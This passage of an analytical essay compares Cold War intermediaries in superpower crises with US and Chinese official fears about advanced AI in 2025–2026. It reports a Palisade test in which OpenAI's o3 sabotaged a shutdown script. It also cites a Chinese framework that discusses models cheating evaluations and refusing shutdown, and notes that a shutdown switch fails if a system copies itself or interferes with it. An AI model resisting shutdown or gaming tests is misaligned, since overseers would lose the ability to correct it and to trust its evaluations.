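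It is hard to see how a European ally could have carried this offer. NATO had formally approved the missiles in Turkey, and Robert Kennedy warned that announcing their removal would tear the alliance apart. The Turkish government had rejected the same trade that day. The National Security Archive explains that the president kept the assurance secret from his allies because they would have seen it as giving in to blackmail. Dobrynin (1962) reported in *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the USA A F Dobrynin* that Robert Kennedy confirmed the understanding on 30 October, on condition that nobody mention a connection with Cuba. Robert Kennedy also handed back a letter from Khrushchev on the subject, Dobrynin wrote, because he wanted the agreement to remain oral.

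The meeting's effect on the outcome is less certain. On the morning of 28 October, before Dobrynin's report arrived, Khrushchev told his colleagues that they faced "nuclear catastrophe" and had to retreat. The leaders' letters and the American military build-up may already have persuaded him.

Kennedy had also prepared a fallback in case Khrushchev refused. Andrew Cordier, an American former senior UN official, would have asked U Thant to publicly propose trading the missiles in Cuba for those in Turkey. Kennedy could then have accepted a trade he did not want to offer openly. Unredacted's *RFK papers unveil original draft cable showing Kennedys secret approach to Castro* (2012) describes a draft message to Brazil, whose ambassador in Havana was to approach Castro. Washington did not turn to a European government in either plan.

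Macmillan's memoirs present British influence more favourably. In *At the end of the day* (2012), Catterall attributes this partly to Macmillan's wish to rebut opponents who said Britain had no influence in Washington. Gulf News' *UK kept in the dark about Cuba crisis* reports that in November 1962 the head of the Joint Intelligence Bureau told Macmillan the Americans had been ready to go to war without consulting Britain. Macmillan sent the Queen a copy of the message.

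The crisis also showed how slowly the two leaders communicated. Khrushchev's letter of 26 October took about half a day to reach Washington in full, and two days later he announced his acceptance over Radio Moscow to save time. On 20 June 1963 the two governments agreed in Geneva to set up a direct teleprinter link, the "hotline". The cable ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, but its messages were encrypted and nobody along the route took part in the exchange. The hotline, agreed after the superpowers' worst scare, made it easier for them to do without go-betweens.

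### Détente, 1969–1975

By the late 1960s many people thought the superpowers had reached a rough balance of terror. Cameron argues that this made a clash seem less likely and opened room for new West European policies. Willy Brandt, West Germany's foreign minister from 1966 and chancellor from 1969, used that room to pursue *Ostpolitik* ("eastern policy"), which aimed to improve relations with the Soviet Union and eastern Europe. He signed a treaty with Moscow on Germany's post-war borders in August 1970 and one with Warsaw that December. The United States, Britain, France and the Soviet Union reached an agreement on Berlin in September 1971. The two German states signed a treaty with each other in December 1972.

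Finland offered in 1969 to host a conference on European security, which opened in Helsinki in July 1973. Neutral delegations often drafted compromise wording when the two blocs could not agree. Thirty-five states signed the Final Act in 1975, in which the West accepted Europe's borders and the East made promises on human rights.

So the dates support the idea that Europeans did more when war seemed unlikely. The cause is harder to identify, because the same balance that made a war over Berlin less likely also gave West Germany less reason to believe the American promise to fight one. American diplomats warned in 1967 that the Soviet build-up would make Europeans question whether the United States would go to war for them, and some later worried that Brandt was seeking his own accommodation with Moscow. In Snyder's terms, West Germany's fear of entrapment was falling while its fear of abandonment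 was rising, and both changes could push Bonn towards an understanding with the Soviet Union.

Brandt mostly negotiated for West Germany and settled its own disputes, rather than acting as a broker between the superpowers. This removed a cause of conflict between them, which may have been worth more than carrying their messages.

Brandt came closest to brokering over Berlin. Bonn had no seat in the four-power talks, but in 1971 his adviser Egon Bahr met secretly with the American and Soviet ambassadors to West Germany, Kenneth Rush and Valentin Falin, and the three men worked out much of the agreement. Bahr had leverage because the Soviets badly wanted the Moscow treaty, and Brandt had made it clear that the West German parliament would not ratify it without a satisfactory settlement for Berlin. Like Schmidt in 1980, Brandt had influence because he could withhold something a superpower wanted.

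The superpowers still negotiated directly with each other on nuclear weapons. The framework for the SALT agreements, announced on 20 May 1971, came largely from private talks between Kissinger and Dobrynin. Lower tension gave Europeans a larger part in settling Europe's borders but almost no part in limiting missiles.

These years also included one brief scare, with much the same leaders in power. On the night of 24–25 October 1973, during a war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, Washington suspected that Moscow was about to send troops to Egypt and put American forces around the world on higher alert. It did not consult its European allies, and several complained. As in 1962, the UN was the third party that helped. The danger passed within a day, when Egypt dropped its request for superpower troops and the Security Council voted to send a force that excluded them.

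### Able Archer and the man in London

From 7 to 11 November 1983 NATO staffs rehearsed the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. East-West relations were already bad. On 1 September a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner, killing all 269 people on board, and new American missiles were about to arrive in West Germany. Since 1981 Soviet intelligence had been running an operation, RYaN, to detect preparations for a surprise nuclear attack. Its officers in Western capitals were told to look for signs such as lights burning late in government ministries.

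Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer at the Soviet embassy in London, saw these instructions. He had been spying for MI6, the British foreign intelligence service, since 1974. He later said that he and his colleagues did not expect an attack, but sent Moscow the alarming details it asked for. MI6 shared his information with the CIA while hiding his identity.

In early 1984, after reading a British intelligence assessment of the Soviet reaction to Able Archer, Margaret Thatcher told officials to consider how to prevent Moscow from misjudging Western intentions and how to raise the matter with the Americans. British officials suggested giving Moscow routine notice of exercises involving nuclear weapons. American officials were sceptical, and a US intelligence estimate of May 1984 concluded that Soviet leaders did not see a real danger of imminent war.

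Reagan had already begun to think differently. He wrote in his diary on 18 November 1983 that the Soviets were so afraid of an attack that someone ought to tell them nobody in Washington intended one. British reporting probably strengthened this view later. It cannot have been the only cause, since that autumn he had also been depressed by a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and had received a briefing on the American war plan.

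Gordievsky was not a broker in the usual sense, because Moscow did not know he was passing anything on. Still, he did what Zartman and Touval expect of a communicator by telling one side something the other would not admit openly. This mattered more in his case than in 1962, when Robert Kennedy and Dobrynin could see for themselves how frightened the other side was.

Thatcher was the more conventional go-between. In September 1983, two months before Able Archer, she concluded from a seminar with academics at Chequers, her country residence, that she should get to know the next generation of Soviet leaders. Mikhail Gorbachev visited her there on 16 December 1984, three months before he took power. Gordievsky later described helping both sides prepare for the visit. MI6 told him what the British foreign secretary planned to raise, and he included it in the KGB's briefings for Gorbachev.

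Thatcher told the BBC the next day that she could do business with Gorbachev. On 22 December she gave Reagan her impressions at Camp David and assured him she had warned Gorbachev that it was pointless to try to divide Britain from the United States. Arran had suspected the same manoeuvre in 1962. Unlike Macmillan during the Cuban crisis, she could be loyal to Washington and still talk to Moscow, because no urgent decision was pending.

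Thatcher did not reopen talks between the superpowers. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, had already visited the White House in September 1984, and in November the two governments announced that he would meet George Shultz, the American secretary of state, in Geneva in January. She did give Reagan, who trusted her, a reason to expect something from Gorbachev, who would soon lead the Soviet Union.

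### How frightened was Moscow in 1983?

In February 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outsiders that reviews American intelligence agencies, completed a secret study of the episode. It concluded that at least some Soviet leaders had been genuinely afraid, that American analysts had been wrong to dismiss the signs, and that Washington might unknowingly have put relations "on a hair trigger". Its evidence included unusual Soviet military precautions during the exercise, such as a higher state of alert for aircraft in East Germany and Poland. The study became public in 2015.

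The historian Simon Miles rejects most of this in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020). In the archives of former Warsaw Pact countries, he found that RYaN was still far from fully working in 1983, and that Eastern intelligence services knew Able Archer was a regular exercise and followed it as one. He found no sign that leaders in Moscow thought an attack was coming. Danilevich likewise remembered great tension in the Soviet General Staff that year but no war scare, and thought the KGB had exaggerated.

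Miles has the better case on the exercise itself. The alert in East Germany and Poland could reflect either ordinary caution or panic, and the review had to infer what Soviet leaders believed from what their forces did. Gordievsky knew what Moscow asked its officers to look for, and those requests are good evidence that somebody there worried about a surprise attack. But from London he could not see how seriously the Politburo took the officers' reports. Miles's sources are also weaker on the few leaders who would have ordered an attack than on Moscow's allies and intelligence services.

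If the review was right, one side was acutely afraid and the other failed to notice. If Miles was right, there was no acute fear. Either way, the superpowers did not both expect war at the same time, so 1983 cannot show what go-betweens achieve when shared fear is highest. It does suggest that they can help when one side is afraid and the other doesn't know it.

### Fear or time?

The Cuban missile crisis and the 1973 alert both fit the idea that acute fear favours direct contact. In each case the superpowers had only hours or days, and only their leaders could order forces to stop. In 1962 they also had to keep secrets from the European allies who would have been the natural go-betweens. Yet in both crises the superpowers also accepted help from the UN, so they did not rely on direct contact alone. They did without mediation by their allies, whose interests they might have to trade away.

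Fear may also have helped go-betweens afterwards. On Cameron's account, failure in Cuba persuaded Khrushchev that confrontation had run its course, and only then could Kennedy deal with the German nuclear question. The test ban followed within a year, though Cuba was only one of the reasons for it, and the effect cannot plausibly have lasted until Brandt's treaties, seven years after the test ban.

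Three cases can't answer this question, partly because they differ in more than the level of fear. The Cuban crisis was a dispute over superpower missiles, while Ostpolitik dealt with German borders, where a West German chancellor was bound to have influence. The hotline existed in 1973 and 1983 but not in 1962. These are also the best-known episodes, and lesser-known ones might show a different pattern.

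Macmillan's trip to Moscow in February 1959, the probable source of the inspection quota, is a counterexample, because war over Berlin was a serious possibility when he went. Khrushchev had given the West six months to accept his terms on Berlin, which left time for Macmillan to visit and for his ideas to circulate. In the Cuban missile crisis, by contrast, Robert Kennedy asked Dobrynin for an answer within a day.

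## What does Washington fear from advanced AI?

Historians of the Cold War can read secret briefings and private diaries, but no such records are open yet for AI. The evidence of what Washington fears is what the government has done and what American officials have said in public, knowing that Beijing, companies and voters were listening.

Americans in and around government talk about three dangers. The first is loss of control, in which an advanced system acts against its makers' intentions and nobody can stop or correct it. The second is misuse by criminals, terrorists or other private actors, for example to carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. The third is that China overtakes the United States. Washington and Beijing could share either of the first two fears, but Beijing is unlikely to fear the third.

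### From Paris to the Action Plan

Vice President JD Vance set out the Trump administration's view at an international AI summit in Paris in February 2025, three weeks after it took office. He said he had not come to talk about AI safety but "about AI opportunity". He accepted that some safety concerns still mattered, but argued that restricting the technology now would protect the companies already in the lead. When a large company asked for safety rules, he said, governments should ask whom the rules would benefit. The only ones he blamed for AI's dangers were authoritarian governments, which he said had used it for surveillance, propaganda and military power. The United States did not sign the summit's declaration.

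Three months later the Commerce Department withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era limit on exports of advanced chips, two days before it was due to take effect. The department's reason was that the rule "would have stifled American innovation", according to Dodge and Hochberg's *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026).

In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, titled *Winning the Race*. Most of the plan is about building faster. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Shifts US AI Policy Toward National Security* (2026) lists its three pillars as innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. The third pillar contains most of the warnings. According to the plan, the most powerful systems may soon create new national security risks in cyberattacks and in the development of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and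 explosive weapons. Under the plan, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small office in the Commerce Department, would test leading models for these risks with the companies that make them. The plan also proposed requiring any institution that receives federal research money to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen their orders and customers.

The plan also dealt with something close to loss of control. It acknowledged that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular answer, and it called for research into making systems easier to understand and control, on the grounds that unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake. This treats the problem as one of reliability and does not consider that a system might resist correction.

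### An order signed at the second attempt

The cyber danger became much more concrete on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic, an American AI company, disclosed that an unreleased model, Mythos Preview, had found thousands of unknown security flaws across every major operating system and browser. One of them was 27 years old.

In late May the White House invited the heads of AI companies to watch Trump sign an order on advanced AI, then cancelled the ceremony. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) attributes the reversal to an overnight campaign by prominent technology figures, including Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. Sacks reportedly called the draft "just something doomers wanted". Trump said he did not want a regulatory "blocker" to get in the way of the US lead over China.

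On 2 June he signed a nearly identical order. It gave federal agencies 30 days to start strengthening their cyber defences. It also set up a clearinghouse under the Treasury where government and companies would find and patch software flaws, and directed the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. The National Security Agency, which handles electronic intelligence, would use secret tests to decide which models were dangerous enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then share such models with the government up to 30 days before giving them to other partners.

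The National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* (2026) describes the order as the administration's first direct response to the national security implications of advanced models. Its timing and its provisions on software flaws suggest that models like Mythos Preview prompted it, though nobody outside the White House can be sure. The order was narrower than the Action Plan. Whether a model is "covered" depends on its cyberattack capabilities, not on whether it can help make a pathogen or tends to evade its developers.

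The order asks developers to cooperate, but they are free to refuse. Some officials had earlier spoken of an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves new medicines, but the order rules this out by stating that it must not be read as authorising compulsory licences or permits. Fear of misuse was still strong enough for Trump to sign the order, which some of his allies had opposed.

### How Trump and Bessent rank the dangers

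Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, has given the clearest ranking of Washington's fears. He told the Economic Club of New York on 23 June 2026 that "the biggest risk to AI is China getting ahead of us". Seth (2026), in *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, understood him to place this above safety and job losses. In September he warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). His ranking matters because he calls himself one of the point people on AI policy and the point person on the economic relationship with China.

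In June Bessent argued that the Chinese were willing to discuss AI only because the Americans were ahead, "so we have to stay ahead". If he is right, even an official who wants an agreement with Beijing has a reason to try to preserve the American lead.

Trump's statements are less orderly. On 14 September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". According to Hindustan Times' *‘Only control AI needs is high IQ President’*, he also called the campaign against AI and data centres a "SICK conspiracy" that pleased only China. The headline of Bolt (2026), *President Trump Isn't Buying the AI Doomsday Talk*, a sympathetic account on a conservative website, sums up his position with his phrase "Whoever Wins AI, Wins". A week later, according to the hostile Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings* (2026), he told the public that robots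 would not be attacking people any time soon. The two outlets hold opposing views of Trump, so their agreement on what he thinks carries some weight.

On 22 September, Trump told the United Nations that American documents would now call AI "super intelligence", or SI, and that he meant to encourage it rather than rein it in (Stan, 2026, *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*). An executive order made the change a week later (White House, 2026, *Fact Sheet*). Researchers had used "superintelligence" for hypothetical systems far more capable than people, the kind that most worry those who fear loss of control. Trump uses the term as praise for the whole industry.

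By November he was conceding more. On 19 November he told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, China, that the technology was "almost completely good, but it's got some bad elements". He said these needed careful management but did not name them. Hürriyet Daily News (2026) reports that he immediately went on to oppose "any form of globalist regulation". That phrase rules out a world regulator more clearly than it rules out a bargain with China. On 4 December, at the site of a chip factory in Arizona, he said super intelligence "might be too super" at times and that "we have to be a little bit careful with that". According to the transcript in RealClearPolitics' *Trump Warns* (2026), he added a few minutes later that "whoever wins SI wins".

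Trump does not deny that there is a danger. In September he boasted that his administration had stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. But he rejects any rule that he thinks would make the United States lose its lead, and he seems to regard his own judgement as a sufficient substitute for such rules.

The invented example of two racing powers shows why the ranking matters. If victory is worth 30 to a power instead of 10, and defeat is an equal loss, the power holds back only when the chance of catastrophe reaches 0.6, rather than 0.2. A president who believes the winner takes everything needs far more evidence of danger before he slows down, even if he takes the warnings seriously.

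### What Bessent said about talks with Beijing

On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US–China Relations in New York that Trump had begun a dialogue with China to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstanding. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, and to set up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents involving their models, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026).

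This is the closest a senior member of the administration has come to publicly describing a shared fear, since a government would not set up an alarm line for incidents it thought impossible. But Bessent did not say which "shared risks" he meant. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries. Trump had said when he agreed to the channel in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

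Ten days later, back from Shenzhen, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi Jinping, the Chinese leader, had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving SI. In the full quotation in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first refers to "any military decisions" but then only to "major military actions", which would leave smaller ones to machines. VOA, the American government's broadcaster, notes that no written statement from the talks contains the agreement.

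One fear in Washington is that commanders will hand too much control to machines. Loss of control can also mean that a system escapes its developers, which could happen without any officer giving it a weapon. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on what the machine recommends. He also said that analysts still lack concrete scenarios of how an AI error might start or prolong a war, and he expected deadly mistakes to recur until a catastrophic one forced everyone to think again. Zartman's doubts about preventive diplomacy are consistent with that expectation.

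In the same interview Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he linked to cyberattacks. He was treating the fear of misuse as another reason to stay ahead of China, whatever Beijing did, whereas a shared fear would have given him a reason to seek Chinese restraint.

He also defended new chip controls. On 16 November, three days before a Trump–Xi summit that Washington wanted to go well, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. Unlike the June order, these restrictions bind American companies and make them lose customers.

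Fear of Chinese superiority has moved policy furthest. Fear of cyberattacks has produced voluntary testing, deadlines for federal agencies and a clearinghouse, while fear of losing control of AI has led to a call for research and, in part, to the incident channel. But the fear of China has pushed policy in more than one direction. The administration withdrew the Diffusion Rule in 2025 in the name of American innovation and still allows China to buy Nvidia's second-tier chip, the H200, under licence. Bessent had voiced differences with the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, over chip restrictions, though he played them down on CNBC.

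### Warnings from companies and Congress

Some of the people building these systems rank the dangers differently. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay calling for slower development. *'High IQ' Trump Says Nobody But He Should Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, an article on the liberal site The National Memo, says he worried that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, were becoming unpredictable and outrunning their makers' safeguards. He wanted outsiders to review the companies' operations and safety standards. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Musk voiced support. Trump's posts about the high-IQ president came two days later.

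Vance told reporters that the companies' support for regulation looked "like a bit of a Trojan Horse". He had voiced the same suspicion in Paris, that safety rules serve whoever is already ahead. The suspicion has some basis, because a slowdown would suit a leading company and rich companies can meet strict rules more easily. But the industry has also spent millions through political committees that oppose federal rules, which makes little sense if it wants regulation to protect it. Musk lobbied against a voluntary order in May, then endorsed Amodei in September. Share prices fell on the Monday after the essay, partly because a slower expansion would mean fewer sales of chips and building materials. A warning deserves more weight when the person giving it could lose money as a result, though that does not make it correct.

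In *Superintelligence is Arriving*, an essay published on 22 November, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people in every field. He wrote that researchers would have to leave the "default path" to avoid a "handover" of society to AI. His employer, Zuckerberg, had lobbied against the May order.

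Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives, shared Wang's essay and wrote that Congress should "pause advanced AI development with urgency" and ban artificial superintelligence, without waiting for 2027. Hers is a minority position, but members of both parties worry about loss of control. In September 2025 Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would have required developers to submit advanced models to the Department of Energy to be evaluated for dangers including loss of control.

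Much of the political pressure concerns other things, however. Before the midterm elections of November 2026, voters complained mainly about data centres near their homes, lost jobs and the effect of AI on their children's education. A Congress that acted on those complaints might well regulate AI heavily, but that would not mean its members feared the same catastrophe as Amodei or wanted a treaty with China.

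### The case against arms control

Other critics think the administration worries too little about China and should not be discussing limits at all. Michaela Dodge is a scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several chip companies. In their July 2026 paper, they call arms control for AI a category error. Treaties on nuclear weapons work by counting objects and capping their number. They argue that AI is a general-purpose capability and that the contest is over its inputs, such as chips, factories, electricity and skilled people. The same model can draft a legal brief, write a fraudulent email and help design a protein, and an inspector would find no change in it.

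They say China favours arms control because it is behind in the most capable models and the hardware to run them, so slowing everyone down would help it catch up. They say it also expects to cheat, because American courts would enforce a treaty at home and the Chinese Communist Party would not. They cite Germany's evasion of the Versailles Treaty and Soviet violations during the Cold War as precedents. They want Washington to deny China chips, software and cloud computing for as long as it can, and cite estimates that the Western advantage in these will last five to ten years.

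The argument about verification is serious, because a computer program leaves no fallout for the other side to detect. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning biological weapons, which did not provide for inspections, and then ran a large secret programme to make them. The claim that arms control favoured Moscow is weaker, because, as Danilevich recalled, the Soviet military thought the missile agreements were a bad deal.

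A slowdown also probably would not help the side that is behind. A freeze that both sides kept would preserve the American lead, much as the test ban that China rejected in 1963 would have kept China behind in nuclear weapons. Slowing down would help Beijing only if it cheated or if the rules spread American technology to others. Dodge and Hochberg expect both, so their case depends on the claim that nobody can check compliance. Yet they also want Washington to track chips worldwide, including those already sold. If officials can trace chips well enough to keep them from China, they could probably count some of them for a treaty. Smuggling that defeated the tracing would also undermine export controls, and the paper describes a case in Singapore in which prosecutors accused three men of misstating where restricted servers were going.

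The paper reports one finding that is hard to reconcile with its conclusion. In May 2025 the research group Palisade tested whether AI models would let a script shut them down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the script in 79 of 100 runs when it had no instruction to allow the shutdown, and in 7 of 100 when it was explicitly told to allow it. The tests were contrived and do not show that a system in ordinary use would behave the same way. A note at the end of the paper discloses that the section describing them is largely the work of Claude, Anthropic's model. Dodge and Hochberg still conclude that systems are developing "a mind of their own" and that it is incredibly important to control their spread. They then recommend going as quickly as possible, arguing that the best counter to a sophisticated AI is a better one. That may hold against a Chinese system, but a faster race gives American developers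 less time to learn how to control their own.

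## What does Beijing fear from advanced AI?

Officials, companies and senators in Washington argue about AI in public, but Chinese officials mostly settle their disagreements before publishing anything. Outsiders see only finished texts, such as summaries of Xi's speeches, guidance from standards committees and replies to reporters. A warning addressed to Chinese regulators is better evidence of what officials believe than the same warning addressed to an American president.

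### What Xi has said

On 25 April 2025 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, held its first study session on AI since 2018. Xinhua, the state news agency, reported in *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025) that Xi said AI brings "unprecedented risks and challenges" as well as unprecedented opportunities. He called for faster lawmaking and systems to monitor the technology, give early warning and respond to emergencies. ChinaTalk, an American newsletter, found this much more specific than earlier Chinese policy statements on AI safety. But these remarks take up one paragraph of a long summary. In the rest, Xi urged China to win superiority in AI, admit where it lagged and master advanced chips and basic software.

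He used "controllable" in two senses. He said AI should be safe, reliable and controllable, and that China's chips and software should be "autonomously controllable", meaning that no foreign government can cut them off. Specialists writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, a Stanford publication, point out that "control" in Chinese AI policy can also mean political control or cybersecurity. So for years, official talk of controllable AI revealed little about whether China's leaders feared a system that escapes its makers' control.

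Xi was more explicit in July 2026, when he attended the World AI Conference in Shanghai for the first time and gave a quarter of his speech to safety. He called for measures "to forestall loss of control", a phrase quoted in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). MIRI, an American institute that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, collects such statements as grounds for an agreement. According to DigiChina, Xi had applied the phrase to future technologies in general at a Politburo session that January, but this was his first known use of it about AI. DigiChina's contributors still doubted that he meant what worries American researchers, a system whose aims diverge from those of its developers.

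On 19 November 2026 he made the point to Trump in person in Shenzhen, saying that the two countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control", the party newspaper Global Times (2026) reported.

### The official lists of dangers

China published its Global AI Governance Action Plan in July 2025, three days after the White House released its own plan. Only one of its thirteen points deals mainly with safety. That point calls for risk assessments and a widely accepted framework for managing AI's dangers. Most of the others cover topics such as infrastructure, data, industry and help for developing countries. Chinese officials wrote the plan for foreign governments, many of which want access to AI more than protection from it.

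The AI Safety Governance Framework is a better guide to official worries. It comes from TC260, a standards committee under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main internet and AI regulator. Researchers, universities and companies including Alibaba and Huawei contributed to version 2.0, published in September 2025. The framework is only guidance, but within four months of the first version the committee had drafted a plan to turn it into technical standards.

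Version 2.0 of the framework covers nearly thirty risks. Sheehan and Singer (2025) explain in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* that it covers catastrophic risks in much more depth than the first version did. The drafters warned that terrorists might use AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and advised developers to keep such material out of their training data. To guard against loss of control, they wanted humans to keep the final decision at critical stages and proposed circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote in a Chinese explainer that the framework had brought AI's existential risks into policy.

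The proposed remedies are limited, however. A one-click shutdown works only if the system has not copied itself elsewhere or interfered with the switch. The drafters proposed even less for open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. They recognized that criminals could use these models to train malicious ones, but recommended only closer assessment of the flaws that open-weight models pass on to models built on them.

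Version 3.0 followed on 14 September 2026, at the opening of China's national cybersecurity week, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고*, a South Korean analysis, reports that the new version discusses models that cheated in evaluations and refused orders to shut down. Version 3.0 also advises giving each AI agent its own identity and as few permissions as possible, requiring a human to approve its high-risk actions, and, when it is retired, revoking its credentials and ending any processes still running. These measures are a more serious response to loss of control than an emergency button.

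But the same document lists "cognitive warfare", threats to ideological security and damage to cultural diversity. It classes supply disruptions caused by other countries' export controls as an inherent safety risk of AI. An appendix on trustworthy AI includes the right not to be forced to take sides. So when a Chinese official tells an American counterpart that both countries face AI safety risks, he may be counting American chip policy among them.

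### Disorder at home, dependence abroad

Binding rules give some indication of which fears come first, unlike lists. Sheehan and Singer write that control of politically sensitive content has mainly driven China's binding AI regulation so far, with privacy, discrimination and jobs as secondary concerns. They did not expect this to change. Version 2.0 also warned of a significant fall in demand for traditional labour, which would worry a government that depends on growth and public order.

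The fear of political disorder overlaps with the fear of losing control of AI, since a system that escaped human control would also escape the party's. The party tolerates no rival centre of power, so it has reason to dislike a system that ignores orders, even without a theory of why the system does so. However, rules about what a chatbot may say on politics do nothing to stop it from resisting a shutdown. They may help prevent catastrophe mainly in an indirect way, because companies already have to file their models with regulators, who could later ask harder questions about them.

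Beijing's other old fear is dependence on American technology. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China sees Beijing as in a decade-long contest over whose chips and models the developing world will use. In her view, this explains its tighter regulation, its willingness to slow the release of models and its hard line on imports of Nvidia chips. Washington allows some sales of those chips and Chinese companies want them, so Beijing must be very worried about dependence to discourage the purchases. If she is right, slower releases in China are weak evidence of alarm about catastrophe, since Beijing had industrial reasons for them too.

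### Safety as containment

Many Chinese analysts suspect that American proposals on AI safety are meant to hold China back. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, a newsletter article whose author has joined unofficial US–China expert meetings, sets out their reasons. Washington calls China a strategic rival and tightens chip controls while asking for cooperation on safety. The United States has no federal AI law, so some Chinese experts ask why it should lead the discussion and why it doesn't first restrain its own companies. Others think Washington tends to seek guardrails when its lead in a technology is small and to rely on pressure when its lead is large.

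Verification makes the suspicion worse. To check what an advanced model can do, inspectors may need its weights, training data and code, and some Chinese experts fear that joint tests would let Americans gather intelligence on Chinese companies. Khrushchev made much the same objection to seismic inspectors. Geopolitechs acknowledges that a promise nobody may check is also a problem. Many Chinese observers also doubt that an agreement would survive the next Congress or president, and the American record on treaties gives them reason to.

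Tong Zhao, a specialist on Chinese nuclear policy at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, has described a similar distrust of nuclear arms control among Chinese strategists. He says they tend to think that a stronger country proposes limits to preserve its advantage, and that Washington will respect China's interests only when China is strong enough to insist on them. Beijing's rejection of the 1963 test ban suggests that this belief is older than AI.

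Scott Bessent says China agreed to talk because the United States leads in AI. If Zhao is right, though, China will become more willing to accept limits as it catches up. In spring 2026, when the two governments agreed to talk, estimates of China's lag ranged from about six months to a year, and most studies found it shrinking. The shrinking lag fits Zhao's view slightly better, but Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview only weeks earlier, and the alarm it caused could explain the timing of the agreement without either theory.

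### "Fear-mongering"

The suspicion surfaced on 14 September 2026, when a reporter asked Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, about Dario Amodei's call for slower development. Guo replied that fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition would disrupt global AI governance and served nobody's interest, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026).

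Guo may have been objecting to the idea of a Chinese threat, not to the idea that AI could be dangerous. Global Times' *AI development concerns common well-being of all humanity* notes that the reporter also mentioned Amodei's claim that Chinese AI threatened American national security, and it translates the key phrase as "spreading threat narratives".

His answer the next day supports this reading. Sina's *事关AI风险，中方再回应* (2026) records that a Bloomberg reporter asked him to elaborate and to say how China assessed the danger of someone using AI to make biological weapons. Guo now said that AI's speed made it more important to strengthen safeguards promptly and "prevent it from getting out of control". He pointed to version 3.0 of the framework, published the day before, and called for a global system built around the United Nations, according to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require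 practice of true multilateralism* (2026). He did not say whether China would slow down if American companies did.

That omission matters more than the phrase about fear-mongering. If Beijing shared the fear, an American slowdown should have appealed to it by reducing the danger and giving Chinese companies time to catch up. Guo's cool response suggests that he expected the proposal to come with restrictions on China, or that Beijing didn't want to seem to agree that AI development should slow.

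### What Chinese laboratories do

The China AI Safety and Development Association is the closest China has to a national AI safety institute. Leading Chinese institutions launched it at the Paris summit in February 2025 as China's counterpart to other countries' safety institutes, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). It is a network of existing organisations and has mainly represented China abroad. It started just as the government's attention was shifting to the use of AI, which China increasingly emphasised after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, according to Carnegie Endowment (2025).

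More testing happens at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute. In July 2025 the laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that promotes AI safety and reports on it in English, published a framework for managing the risks of advanced AI. The framework covers dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons, deception and self-replication, and for each it sets a "yellow line" as an early warning and a "red line" that developers should not cross. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* describes the framework as requiring tests for extreme risks before release, though it binds only developers who choose to adopt it.

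None of the mid-2025 models that the laboratory tested under the framework crossed a red line. Some reasoning models crossed the yellow line for self-replication or deception, and the testers could not rule out that most models had crossed it for biological and chemical risks. According to headlines in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, an archive of its 2026 newsletters, safeguards against misuse improved early in the year while safety against loss of control stagnated, and Concordia's risk indices had risen severalfold by August. Concordia wants the two countries to cooperate and helped write the Shanghai framework, so it has some reason to present Chinese safety work favourably, which makes its bad news more convincing.

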